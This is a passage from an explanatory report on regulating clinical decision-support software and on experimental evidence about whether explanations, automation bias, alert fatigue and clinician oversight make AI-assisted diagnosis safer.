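| Criterion | Antibiotic suggestion | Sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Met, because it reads entries in the record | Met if it uses occasional test results, but not if it analyses hourly readings of heart rate and oxygen |
| Information | Met | Depends on the same distinction |
| Recommendation | Met if it offers a list. A single drug fails, but FDA will not enforce the rules if no other option is appropriate | Not met, because it gives a specific diagnostic output |
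| Review | Met if the doctor has time and can see the basis | Not met, because the decision is urgent |
| Result | Not regulated as a device, or not enforced | Regulated as a device |

A better explanation would not change the result for the alarm, because the score would still support an urgent decision even if it were a simple sum of points that the nurse could check on paper.

Whether the antibiotic program meets the review criterion depends on how doctors are supposed to use it. If the developer also promotes it for patients with suspected sepsis, the choice of drug becomes urgent and the program should fail. The developer can avoid this by stating that the program is not for emergencies, but a doctor with a very sick patient may use it anyway.

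### When evidence has to replace review

Software that fails the criteria generally has to meet FDA's rules for devices, which usually require a review before sale if the risk is more than low. The developer may show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can use a separate route called De Novo, and the riskiest devices need full approval. This division of labour is sensible because, if a nurse has no time to check the reasoning behind an alarm, somebody should check beforehand how often the alarm is right.

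In practice, however, American hospitals used sepsis alerts for years before the FDA first authorised an AI tool for diagnosing sepsis, in April 2024.

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to screen for diabetic retinopathy without a specialist checking the result. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness. Staff in a family doctor's practice photograph both eyes. If the software detects more than mild disease, it recommends a visit to an eye specialist. Otherwise, it recommends another screening in 12 months. Most family doctors could not reliably check this result by looking at the photographs.

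The developer therefore had to show that the results were accurate. Its founder, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had no experience of retinal imaging and received about four hours of training. Specialists at a reading centre independently examined more detailed images of the same eyes. The software correctly identified 87.2% of the people with more than mild disease and 90.7% of those without it. The researchers had set minimum targets of 85% and 82.5% in advance.

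If 100 of every 1,000 people screened have the disease, these figures mean that the software finds about 87 of them and misses 13. It also refers about 84 people who do not have it, so nearly half of the referrals are unnecessary. An unnecessary visit to a specialist takes time and money but does little harm. Missed cases are worse, although retinopathy usually progresses slowly enough for the next screening to catch many of them.

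FDA also set conditions for later products of this type, including clinical performance data, a training programme for users, tests of whether that training works, and instructions that explain how image quality affects the result. These conditions cover taking a good photograph, the part of the task that people still do.

Like a level 4 car, the eye software works without supervision within stated limits, in this case on the type of patient and the camera. Unlike the sepsis alert, it also has something close to a safe state, because staff can retake photographs that are too poor to analyse or send the patient to a specialist. The doctor can also intervene without understanding the software, for instance by referring a patient who has a negative result but complains of blurred vision.

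Software that acts on its own result could not use the exemption either. A program that renewed repeat prescriptions without a doctor would have no professional to advise, and nobody would review its reasons before the patient received the drug. The evidence would have to cover both the accuracy of a single test and the program's ability to recognise when a patient's condition had changed and a renewal was no longer safe.

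### The health-record rule and its repeal

A separate US rule, from the federal office for health information technology (ONC), gave hospitals information about predictive tools whether or not FDA regulated the tools. ONC certifies electronic health-record software, and almost every hospital uses certified software because it is required for a Medicare programme that affects hospitals' payments. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) cites survey data in which 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified system in 2024.

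From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give users access to 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these covered who built and paid for the tool, its purpose and intended patients, its known risks, its training data, how the developer validated it, how well it performed, and plans for maintaining it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) explains that the duty applied only to tools supplied as part of the certified software. A hospital that bought a separate sepsis program might therefore not benefit.

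ONC proposed abolishing these requirements in December 2025. The proposal was part of a larger package that drew more than 6,400 comments, and the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support rules, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. ONC removed only 14 of the 34 certification criteria it had proposed to remove. But it went ahead with the repeal for predictive tools, as National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports. ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026, and the repeal takes effect on 28 December.

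ONC's reasoning relies on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. This is plausible because the information describes the tool, not the patient. But it is useful to the hospital committee that decides whether to turn on a sepsis alert, and to whoever later investigates the cases the alert missed. Low use by clinicians is therefore a weak reason to stop requiring developers to supply the information, though it is a good reason to redesign the screen.

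Hospitals can still require in their contracts that clinicians be able to check the software's reasoning. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to accept what the developer offers. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians objected to having to vet AI themselves, and that ONC may return to the subject in a later rule.

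The repeal makes FDA's guidance more important, because its list for the review criterion covers much of what was repealed. A developer that claims the exemption has a reason to publish its training data and validation results. However, FDA doesn't routinely check such claims, and the January 2026 change made the expected description of the algorithm less specific.

### The European approach

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, (EU) 2017/745, has applied since May 2021 and contains no exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can check. Software is generally a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating individual patients. FDA lists drug interaction warnings among the functions that can be exempt, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017, under the previous law, that prescribing software that uses a patient's data to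 detect interactions and excessive doses is a medical device.

The Regulation instead grades software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. An outside body must assess software in all three classes. The antibiotic program would therefore need this assessment even if it explained every suggestion perfectly, and the sepsis alert would probably be in class IIb or III.

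Manufacturers must also reduce risks from the device's ergonomic features and the place of use, and take account of users' knowledge, experience and training. For the sepsis alert, this could mean testing whether a nurse in a noisy ward can tell an urgent alert from a routine reminder. The instructions must be easy for the intended users to understand and must state the device's purpose, the intended patients and users, the expected performance, the remaining risks and any training required.

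None of this clearly entitles a clinician to the reasons for an individual output. The Regulation requires, where applicable, information that helps professionals verify whether a device is suitable, but this concerns the choice of device, not a particular alert. The AI Act should partly fill this gap from August 2028, when it will require that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output.

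The Regulation has stronger provisions for cases where people misunderstand a device. Its definition of an incident includes mistakes caused by poor ergonomics and inadequate information from the manufacturer. If a nurse dismisses a sepsis alert because the screen displays the score misleadingly, and the patient suffers serious harm, the manufacturer must report the incident even though the software calculated the score correctly.

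## Do explanations help clinicians notice when the software is wrong?

The exemption in US law assumes that clinicians who can see the basis of a recommendation will notice when it is unsound. In experiments so far, software has often made clinicians more accurate, and explanations have sometimes improved their accuracy a little further, but there is hardly any evidence that explanations help them reject wrong advice.

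### How the common methods work

Most explanations of medical software are post hoc, meaning a separate step produces them for a model that was not built to be readable.

Feature attribution estimates how much each input affected the model's output. Suppose a sepsis model uses only two readings and triggers an alert at a risk of 30%.

| Lactate | Heart rate | Risk of sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 5% |
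| High | Normal | 15% |
| Normal | High | 10% |
| High | High | 40% |

A patient with high lactate and a high heart rate has a risk of 40%, up from a starting risk of 5%. SHAP, a widely used method based on game theory, divides this 35-point increase between the two readings by adding them in every possible order and averaging the effect of each. High lactate adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its share is 20. A high heart rate adds 5 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, so its share is 15.

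A nurse who knows that the patient has just climbed the stairs might subtract the 15 points for heart rate and conclude that the risk is 25%. But the model's output for high lactate and a normal heart rate is 15%. The shares add up correctly but don't show that more than half of the added risk comes from the combination of the two. LIME, another common method, varies the inputs slightly and fits a simple formula to the changes in the output. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* lists sepsis risk among the uses of both methods.

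A counterfactual is a small change to the inputs that would have changed the result. Here, the alert would have stayed off if the heart rate had been normal, and knowing that is more useful to this nurse than a share of 15 points. Some counterfactuals don't help, such as one saying that the alert would have stayed off if the patient were 20 years younger. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 118 people saw counterfactuals, LIME or a type of heat map. Counterfactuals did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not experts.

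Heat maps show which parts of an image influenced the software's output, much as attribution does for readings. Grad-CAM, a common method, uses a late stage of the network, which represents the image as a coarse grid of detected patterns. It weights each pattern by how much a small increase in it would raise the score for, say, pneumonia, then colours the cells where the weighted patterns are strongest. On an X-ray 35 centimetres wide, each cell of a typical seven-by-seven grid is about five centimetres across, so the map can't outline a small lesion.

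As with driving models, the map shows which part of the image influenced the software, but not why. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues point out in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) that a dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature in the highlighted part of a mole will assume that the software used it, although the software may have responded to something else there.

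Software can also retrieve similar past cases. For a suspicious mole, it might show the five most similar images on file, four of which turned out to show melanomas. A doctor can compare them with the mole by eye, but the software may have matched them on something irrelevant, such as a ruler in the picture.

Finally, a language model can write out its reasons, for example that a rising lactate and falling blood pressure make sepsis more likely than dehydration. This is the easiest kind of explanation to read, but like a driving model's written reasoning, it may be a rationalisation.

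### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested the assumption most directly, in an experiment published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. Their 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each saw descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or more than one of these. Accuracy was the share of assessments that were correct, according to The Hospitalist.

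The clinicians first assessed two cases without software, then six with predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps as well, while the other 231 saw only the predictions.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models. The researchers trained it to predict age but presented it as a predictor of pneumonia, so it rated anyone aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted bones, whose density changes with age, instead of the lungs.

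| | Accuracy without heat maps | Accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 73.0% | Not applicable |
| Accurate model | 75.9% (+2.9 points) | 77.4% (+4.4 points) |
| Biased model | 61.7% (−11.3 points) | 63.9% (−9.1 points) |

With the biased model, clinicians gave about 11 fewer correct answers in every 100 than they did without software. Adding heat maps recovered about two of those answers, but that could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 percentage points to a gain of 7.2. A moderate benefit is therefore still possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about four points less accurate than with no software.

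A bright collarbone on the heat map was a fairly plain clue, because any hospital doctor knows that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs. Jabbour commented that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Someone unfamiliar with heat maps may mistake the bright area for noise. A sentence saying that the patient's age had raised the score might have worked better, but the experiment tested only images.

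The clinicians also could not examine the patients, and they had only three cases in which to notice a biased model's pattern of errors. On a ward, they might eventually notice that the model seems to diagnose pneumonia in every elderly patient, whether or not they were shown a heat map.

### More confidence, and sometimes more accuracy

The heat maps in Jabbour's experiment came from a general method, whereas Chanda and colleagues built explanations specifically for dermatologists. Fourteen specialists examined 3,611 magnified images and marked the features that distinguish melanoma from harmless moles, and the researchers trained their software to detect those features. The software names each feature it finds, such as "grey patterns", outlines it, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features.

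In the experiment, 116 participants diagnosed images first on their own, then with the software's diagnosis, and finally with its explanations too. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles that participants identified correctly.

| | Alone | With diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
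| Agreement with the software | Not applicable | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the software was wrong | Not applicable | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Seeing the software's diagnosis alone clearly helped clinicians, but adding explanations brought no significant further improvement. The explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the software by about 18%. Agreement with wrong diagnoses rose by 4.8 points, which may be chance, since the confidence interval runs from −1.2 to 10.9. At best, the explanations reduced agreement with wrong diagnoses by about one point, so any benefit of the kind regulators hope for is probably very small.

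Clinicians also trusted the software about equally whether it displayed low or high certainty, with average ratings of 6.96 and 6.95 out of 10. A dermatologist who becomes more confident but not much more accurate may be less likely to ask a colleague or take a biopsy.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results from a later experiment with a modified version of the software. Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images with the software's diagnosis alone, then the same images with explanations. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a significant gain but equal to less than half an image per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change.

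The researchers suggest three possible reasons for the better result: participants did not have to rate their confidence and trust as they went along, the software was more accurate, and it showed only the explanation with the highest certainty. But everyone saw the explanations while looking at the same images a second time, which may help by itself. The researchers think this effect was small, citing evidence that doctors remember medical images poorly.

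The researchers also tracked where the dermatologists looked. With explanations, the dermatologists' eyes paused an average of 22.7 times on images where they disagreed with the software and 16.7 times where they agreed. Without explanations, the averages were 19.6 and 14.2. In both conditions, their eyes paused more often when they disagreed, perhaps because difficult images cause both disagreement and a longer search.

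In another experiment described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, heat maps also did little to improve neurosurgeons' accuracy. The 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with the software's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant.

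### Radiologists and a language model's reasons

The strongest apparent support for explanations comes from research on language models. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases, either without help or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

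Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

The detailed results do not fit that conclusion well. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when asked to reason step by step, compared with 15 when it gave a diagnosis alone, so one group received better advice. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after adjustment for this difference. But there was no significant benefit when the analysis included only cases in which the model was equally right or wrong in every format.

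The important number is how often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis.

| Format | Share who followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the brief explanation was correct |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 63.3% or 80.0%, depending on whether the explanation was correct |

Step-by-step reasoning was much better than a list of five diagnoses at helping radiologists notice the model's errors, but no better than hardly any explanation. Its overall advantage over a diagnosis alone seems to come from better advice and from radiologists following correct advice more often. The comparison on errors is rough because the model was wrong in only four cases with step-by-step reasoning, and these were not always the cases it got wrong with the other formats.

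The list result is surprising because doctors routinely consider several possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses makes people less likely to think of a sixth. If so, the FDA's old preference for several options over a single recommendation may not have protected patients as well as it seemed.

### Plausible is not the same as faithful

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model is correct, and that pursuing plausibility as a goal is an ethical problem.

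Asking doctors whether an explanation makes sense measures only plausibility. Testing faithfulness requires changing the stated cause and running the model again, as with the edited road scenes for driving models. Chanda and colleagues did this in 2024 by scrambling the pixels that the heat map marked as important and measuring how much the output changed. A tester can add a comparison by scrambling an equally large area elsewhere. Suppose the software gives a mole a 90% chance of being melanoma, and there is a ruler at the edge of the picture:

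| What the tester scrambles | Result if the heat map is faithful | Result if the ruler is the real cause |
|---|---|---|
| The highlighted part of the mole | Falls to 35% | Stays at 88% |
| An equal area that includes the ruler | Stays at 87% | Falls to 40% |

The two heat maps would look equally convincing to a dermatologist because both highlight the mole. However, scrambling the skin in the image may change the output simply because the scrambled skin looks odd.

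A tester can check written reasons the same way, by changing the fact they cite, for instance by entering a normal lactate. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) instead uses activation patching, in which the tester copies internal values from one run of the model into another to see whether the values that affect the answer also affect the explanation. More plausible explanations tended to be more faithful by this measure. This is mildly reassuring, but the sample was small, the questions were not medical, and another language model judged the plausibility.

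In Jabbour's experiment, the biased model's heat map was apparently faithful, because a model trained to predict age would use the bones, but it was implausible as an explanation of pneumonia. This should have been the easiest kind of error to catch, yet the clinicians' accuracy still fell by about nine points. Clinicians need faithful explanations to check a model's reasoning, but faithfulness is clearly not enough.

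### Validate, simplify or make checkable?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods can't reliably support decisions about individual patients. They prefer rigorous validation, which means measuring performance first on data the developers held back and then on patients from elsewhere. They also caution against requiring explanations for clinical use. Babic and colleagues made a similar case in *Science*, calling what people gain from post hoc explanations "ersatz understanding" (quoted in Health Exec, *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*).

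The experiments mostly support this criticism. Validation would also have easily exposed the bias in Jabbour's model, without a heat map. If a hospital had tested it on 200 patients over 80, only half of whom had pneumonia, the model would have given nearly all of them a high likelihood of pneumonia.

Validation measures how often a model is right across many patients, but a clinician has to decide about one. If 30 of 100 sepsis alerts are correct, a nurse can't tell from that figure which 30. None of these experiments tested whether clinicians catch more of a model's errors when they know its error rate, so the experiments are stronger evidence against explanations than for using validation in their place at the bedside.

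Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, agrees that explaining complex models is a mistake but proposes instead using models that people can read directly. The explanation is then the calculation itself, so it can't misrepresent how the model reached its result. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that most developers never try to build such a model and that it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever need a complex one.

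The first version of the dermatology software is a partial test of this idea. A neural network, which nobody can read directly, detects the features, but the final step from features to diagnosis is a simple count. Its balanced accuracy was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network, so the readable final step did not reduce accuracy, at least in this task. However, clinicians were not significantly more accurate with the software's explanations than with the diagnosis alone.

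The 2025 version was less readable. To make it more accurate, the developers had it output the diagnosis and the features separately, so the diagnosis no longer had to follow from the features on the screen. Clinicians did improve with this version, which is a problem for Rudin's argument if the aim is to help clinicians make better decisions, but not if the aim is to let an investigator establish why the software made a mistake.

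Chanda and colleagues take a third position. They accept that software limited to familiar features may miss patterns people have never noticed, but think the restriction is worthwhile because dermatologists can verify the software's explanations. For example, a dermatologist can check whether the outlined area contains grey patterns. In the 2024 study, clinicians more involved in this kind of skin examination benefited slightly more from the explanations, which fits the argument. In the 2025 study, the researchers found no such link, but they measured experience in years rather than by involvement in these examinations.

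This position is the most plausible of the three for use at the bedside, but whether it holds depends on what kind of mistake the software has made. If the list of reasons includes a lactate of 4.1 and the nurse knows that the laboratory mixed up two samples, she can reject the alert. If the model gives too much weight to a correct lactate, the list helps her much less. If the model ignores a recent transfusion, the transfusion won't be on the list, so she has to think of it herself. Explanations should therefore help most when the inputs are wrong, but none of the experiments above tested that case separately.

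A good experiment would give clinicians facts that the software lacks. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes a suitable simulated intensive care unit, where doctors assessed six patients with sepsis. They reviewed the patient data and examined a mannequin before a nurse asked them for a prescription. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports another useful design, in which researchers shuffled the reasons for an insulin dose without telling the doctors. If doctors accept a dose just as often with shuffled reasons as with real ones, they are not checking the reasons.

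Explanations may be more useful before clinicians start using the software. When Chanda and colleagues compared heat maps from about 200 images in 2024, the ordinary network's attention was about four times as strong inside the mole as on the surrounding skin, while their own software's was 36 times as strong. A dermatologist looking at one patient's heat map could not have seen that difference. An evaluator who finds that heat maps highlight bones in 150 of 200 chest X-rays has good reason to reject a pneumonia model, even if one such image would mean little to a busy doctor. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports that some clinics already use heat maps for quality assurance, but also that tools based on them were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease on X-rays. An evaluator should therefore run the scrambling test before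 relying on heat maps.

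## Does a clinician who can overrule the software make care safer?

Clinicians can nearly always overrule decision support, but this protects patients only if they do it in the right cases. Explanations have done little to help them recognise those cases. In experiments, many clinicians accepted deliberately wrong advice, and prescribing records show that clinicians also dismiss warnings they should have acted on.

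### Following wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. They chose a BI-RADS category for each image, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

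| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the suggestions were correct, so experience mattered almost entirely for rejecting wrong ones. Even the most experienced readers successfully rejected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. The radiologists also departed from correct suggestions in about one case in five, so they were not simply copying what they saw.

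The size of the drop is uncertain. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not compare these results with readings done without AI, so the radiologists might have misjudged some of the 12 images anyway. An error rate of 12 in 40 is also far higher than a hospital would accept. Software that erred less often would cause fewer mistakes in total, though radiologists might trust each suggestion more.

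A smaller experiment, described in Sánchez's (2026) review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, included the missing comparison. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Where the software missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, from AuntMinnie, adds that they looked at these cancers less often and for less time when using the software. The test set contained unusually many software errors, but the result still matters for oversight. When the software missed a cancer, the readers had no advice to overrule, and they apparently took the lack of a prompt as reassurance.

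Experience may help protect clinicians against the software's false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed brain scans on which the AI had wrongly marked aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these cases as unremarkable without the software but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each group's figures come from only 30 readings, so the unchanged result among very experienced readers may be partly luck.

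Language models pose a similar problem, but they offer a whole diagnosis with an argument for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

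Doctors given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. If the damage was confined to the three altered cases, the loss on each was about 28 points. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, but about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show that the training was useless. But a hospital should not expect a training course alone to satisfy its duty of oversight.

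Doctors are also vulnerable to wrong advice from people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced diagnostic accuracy about equally whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or a human expert. A nurse who reads a wrong score may therefore do no worse than one who hears a confident but mistaken consultant. But the software can repeat its mistake in every hospital that uses it.

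Evidence from ordinary consultations is less alarming. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes whether a chatbot had assisted the consultation, and did little better than chance. They took this as evidence that doctors were not copying the chatbot. This result is reassuring about wholesale copying, but the notes could also have looked alike because the chatbot and the doctors usually agreed. The comparison also did not isolate cases in which the chatbot was wrong.

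### Dismissing right advice

Alert fatigue is the opposite failure. Clinicians who see many unhelpful warnings start to dismiss warnings quickly, including useful ones. Prescribing software has caused this for decades because it can warn about every possible interaction, allergy and duplicate prescription.

Karen Nanji and colleagues published a study in 2014 of about two million medication orders from American outpatient clinics. The orders produced 157,483 alerts, and prescribers overrode 52.6% of them. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged 53% appropriate. Out of every 100 alerts, prescribers therefore accepted about 47, overrode about 28 appropriately and overrode about 25 inappropriately.

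The share of overrides that were appropriate varied widely by type of alert. Reviewers considered 92% of overrides of allergy warnings appropriate, perhaps because many recorded "allergies" are old or mild reactions. For warnings about patients with poor kidney function, the figure was only 12%. Prescribers overrode the two types about equally often (77% of allergy warnings and 78% of kidney warnings), so a hospital that used the override rate to decide which alerts to switch off would treat them almost alike. It should instead redesign the kidney warnings and remove many of the allergy warnings.

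A high override rate can mean that clinicians are exercising good judgement or that they have stopped reading the alerts. Somebody has to review individual cases to find out which.

### The arithmetic of a sepsis alarm

The sepsis alert that has served as an example throughout has a well-known counterpart. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record software, sold a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals used before anyone independent had evaluated it. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan did so in 2021, using 38,455 hospital stays. As Sánchez reports, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases and stayed silent in 83% of stays without sepsis. About 7% of the stays involved sepsis, which gives roughly these numbers per 1,000 stays:

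| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 23 | 47 | 70 |
| No sepsis | 158 | 772 | 930 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Only about one alert in eight was correct, mainly because patients without sepsis were so much more common that even a modest false-alarm rate among them produced far more false alarms than correct alerts. If the model had raised no alert in 95% of stays without sepsis and still found the same 23 cases, there would have been about 47 false alarms, and one alert in three would have been correct. Raising the alert threshold reduces false alarms, but normally also means missing more cases.

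One correct alert in eight might be acceptable for a disease that kills quickly. If each check takes ten minutes, staff spend about 80 minutes checking alerts for every true case. But clinicians had already recognised and treated many of those patients. Wong and colleagues found that only 7% of the patients with sepsis both triggered an alert and did not get antibiotics in time. In the table, that is about five people, or one for every 36 alerts, so staff would spend six hours checking alerts for each patient whose care the alert might have improved.

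Given these numbers, a nurse might stop responding to alerts, because dismissing every one unread would be right almost nine times out of ten. She could not discover that the software had missed 47 other patients, because she sees one alert at a time.

Epic revised the model in 2022. STAT, a health news outlet, reported that the company now recommended training it on a hospital's own patients before use and had adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. The new version also relied less on whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. This matters for intervention because a model that uses the order as a predictor will often alert doctors to sepsis they already suspect. The 2021 figures describe the old version, so a hospital that uses the new one has to measure its performance again.

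A system called TREWS, developed at Johns Hopkins University, had better results. Adams and colleagues (2022) monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals and analyzed outcomes for 6,877 sepsis patients whom the system had flagged before anyone gave antibiotics. Adjusted hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. A companion study found that clinicians evaluated 89% of alerts and confirmed 38% of those.

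Nobody randomised patients to a prompt response, so the cause of the lower mortality is uncertain. Wards with enough staff to confirm alerts promptly probably also do other things well. Clinicians may also respond faster to patients who look very ill, which would make the benefit seem smaller than it was. The lead developer also founded a company that sells the system. Even so, an alert can save a patient only by changing what somebody does, so hospitals where staff answer 89% of alerts are much better placed to benefit than those where staff have learned to ignore them. Whether staff respond probably depends as much on the proportion of alerts that are correct as on training.

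### Do a clinician and software together beat either alone?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled results from experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. MIT Sloan reports that it covered 370 results from 106 experiments in many fields. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than whichever was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, but they still usually did better than people alone.

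Combinations of people and AI did best when people outperformed the AI on their own, and when the task was to create something. In decision tasks, which include most of medicine, they tended to do worse than the better of the two alone. That comparison is a demanding standard, since a hospital may not know beforehand whether its doctors or the software will do better on its own patients. But it is the right standard for a claim that human oversight adds safety, because the alternative may be to let accurate software decide.

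A simple calculation explains how oversight can make matters worse. Let a be the share of cases in which the software is right, c the share of its errors that the clinician corrects, and w the share of its correct outputs that the clinician wrongly overrules. The accuracy of the two together is then

a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

The clinician improves on the software's accuracy only if (1 − a)c is greater than aw, where a is the share of cases the software gets right, c is the share of its errors the clinician corrects, and w is the share of its correct outputs the clinician wrongly overrules. Suppose the software is right in 90% of cases and the clinician corrects 40% of its errors, a better rate than in most of the experiments above. The clinician then improves accuracy only if they wrongly overrule fewer than 4.4% of the correct outputs. If the software is right in 98% of cases, that limit falls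 to 0.8%, so the clinician has to be more selective as the software improves. This calculation counts every mistake equally, though, and a clinician who rarely intervenes but catches the fatal errors could still make care safer.

Diagnosis with a language model fits this pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors six difficult written cases. Doctors who had GPT-4 as well as their usual references had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it. That difference was not statistically significant, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

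The trial used written cases, which present the relevant facts in tidy form, whereas a doctor has to find them by questioning and examining a patient. Its results therefore do not show that the doctors should have left the diagnosis to GPT-4. The trial also did not test why access to GPT-4 helped so little. The doctors may have asked it poor questions, or rejected good suggestions that contradicted their first idea. Later work is somewhat more favourable. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) mentions a trial with GPT-4 that found a modest improvement in patient-care tasks, and research suggesting larger benefits when doctors also receive AI training.

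Results are better in breast cancer screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial of 105,934 women, described by Sánchez, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76), so the software probably did not cause radiologists to miss dangerous tumours more often. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

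The contrast with Goh's trial may come from how easily a clinician can check the output. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram in seconds by looking at that spot, whereas a doctor checking a diagnosis has to redo much of the reasoning. Sánchez offers this as a hypothesis, and the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

### What happens when the software is off

To overrule the software, a clinician needs to be able to do the task without it. Bainbridge predicted that this skill would fade with disuse, and a 2025 colonoscopy study provides an early measurement.

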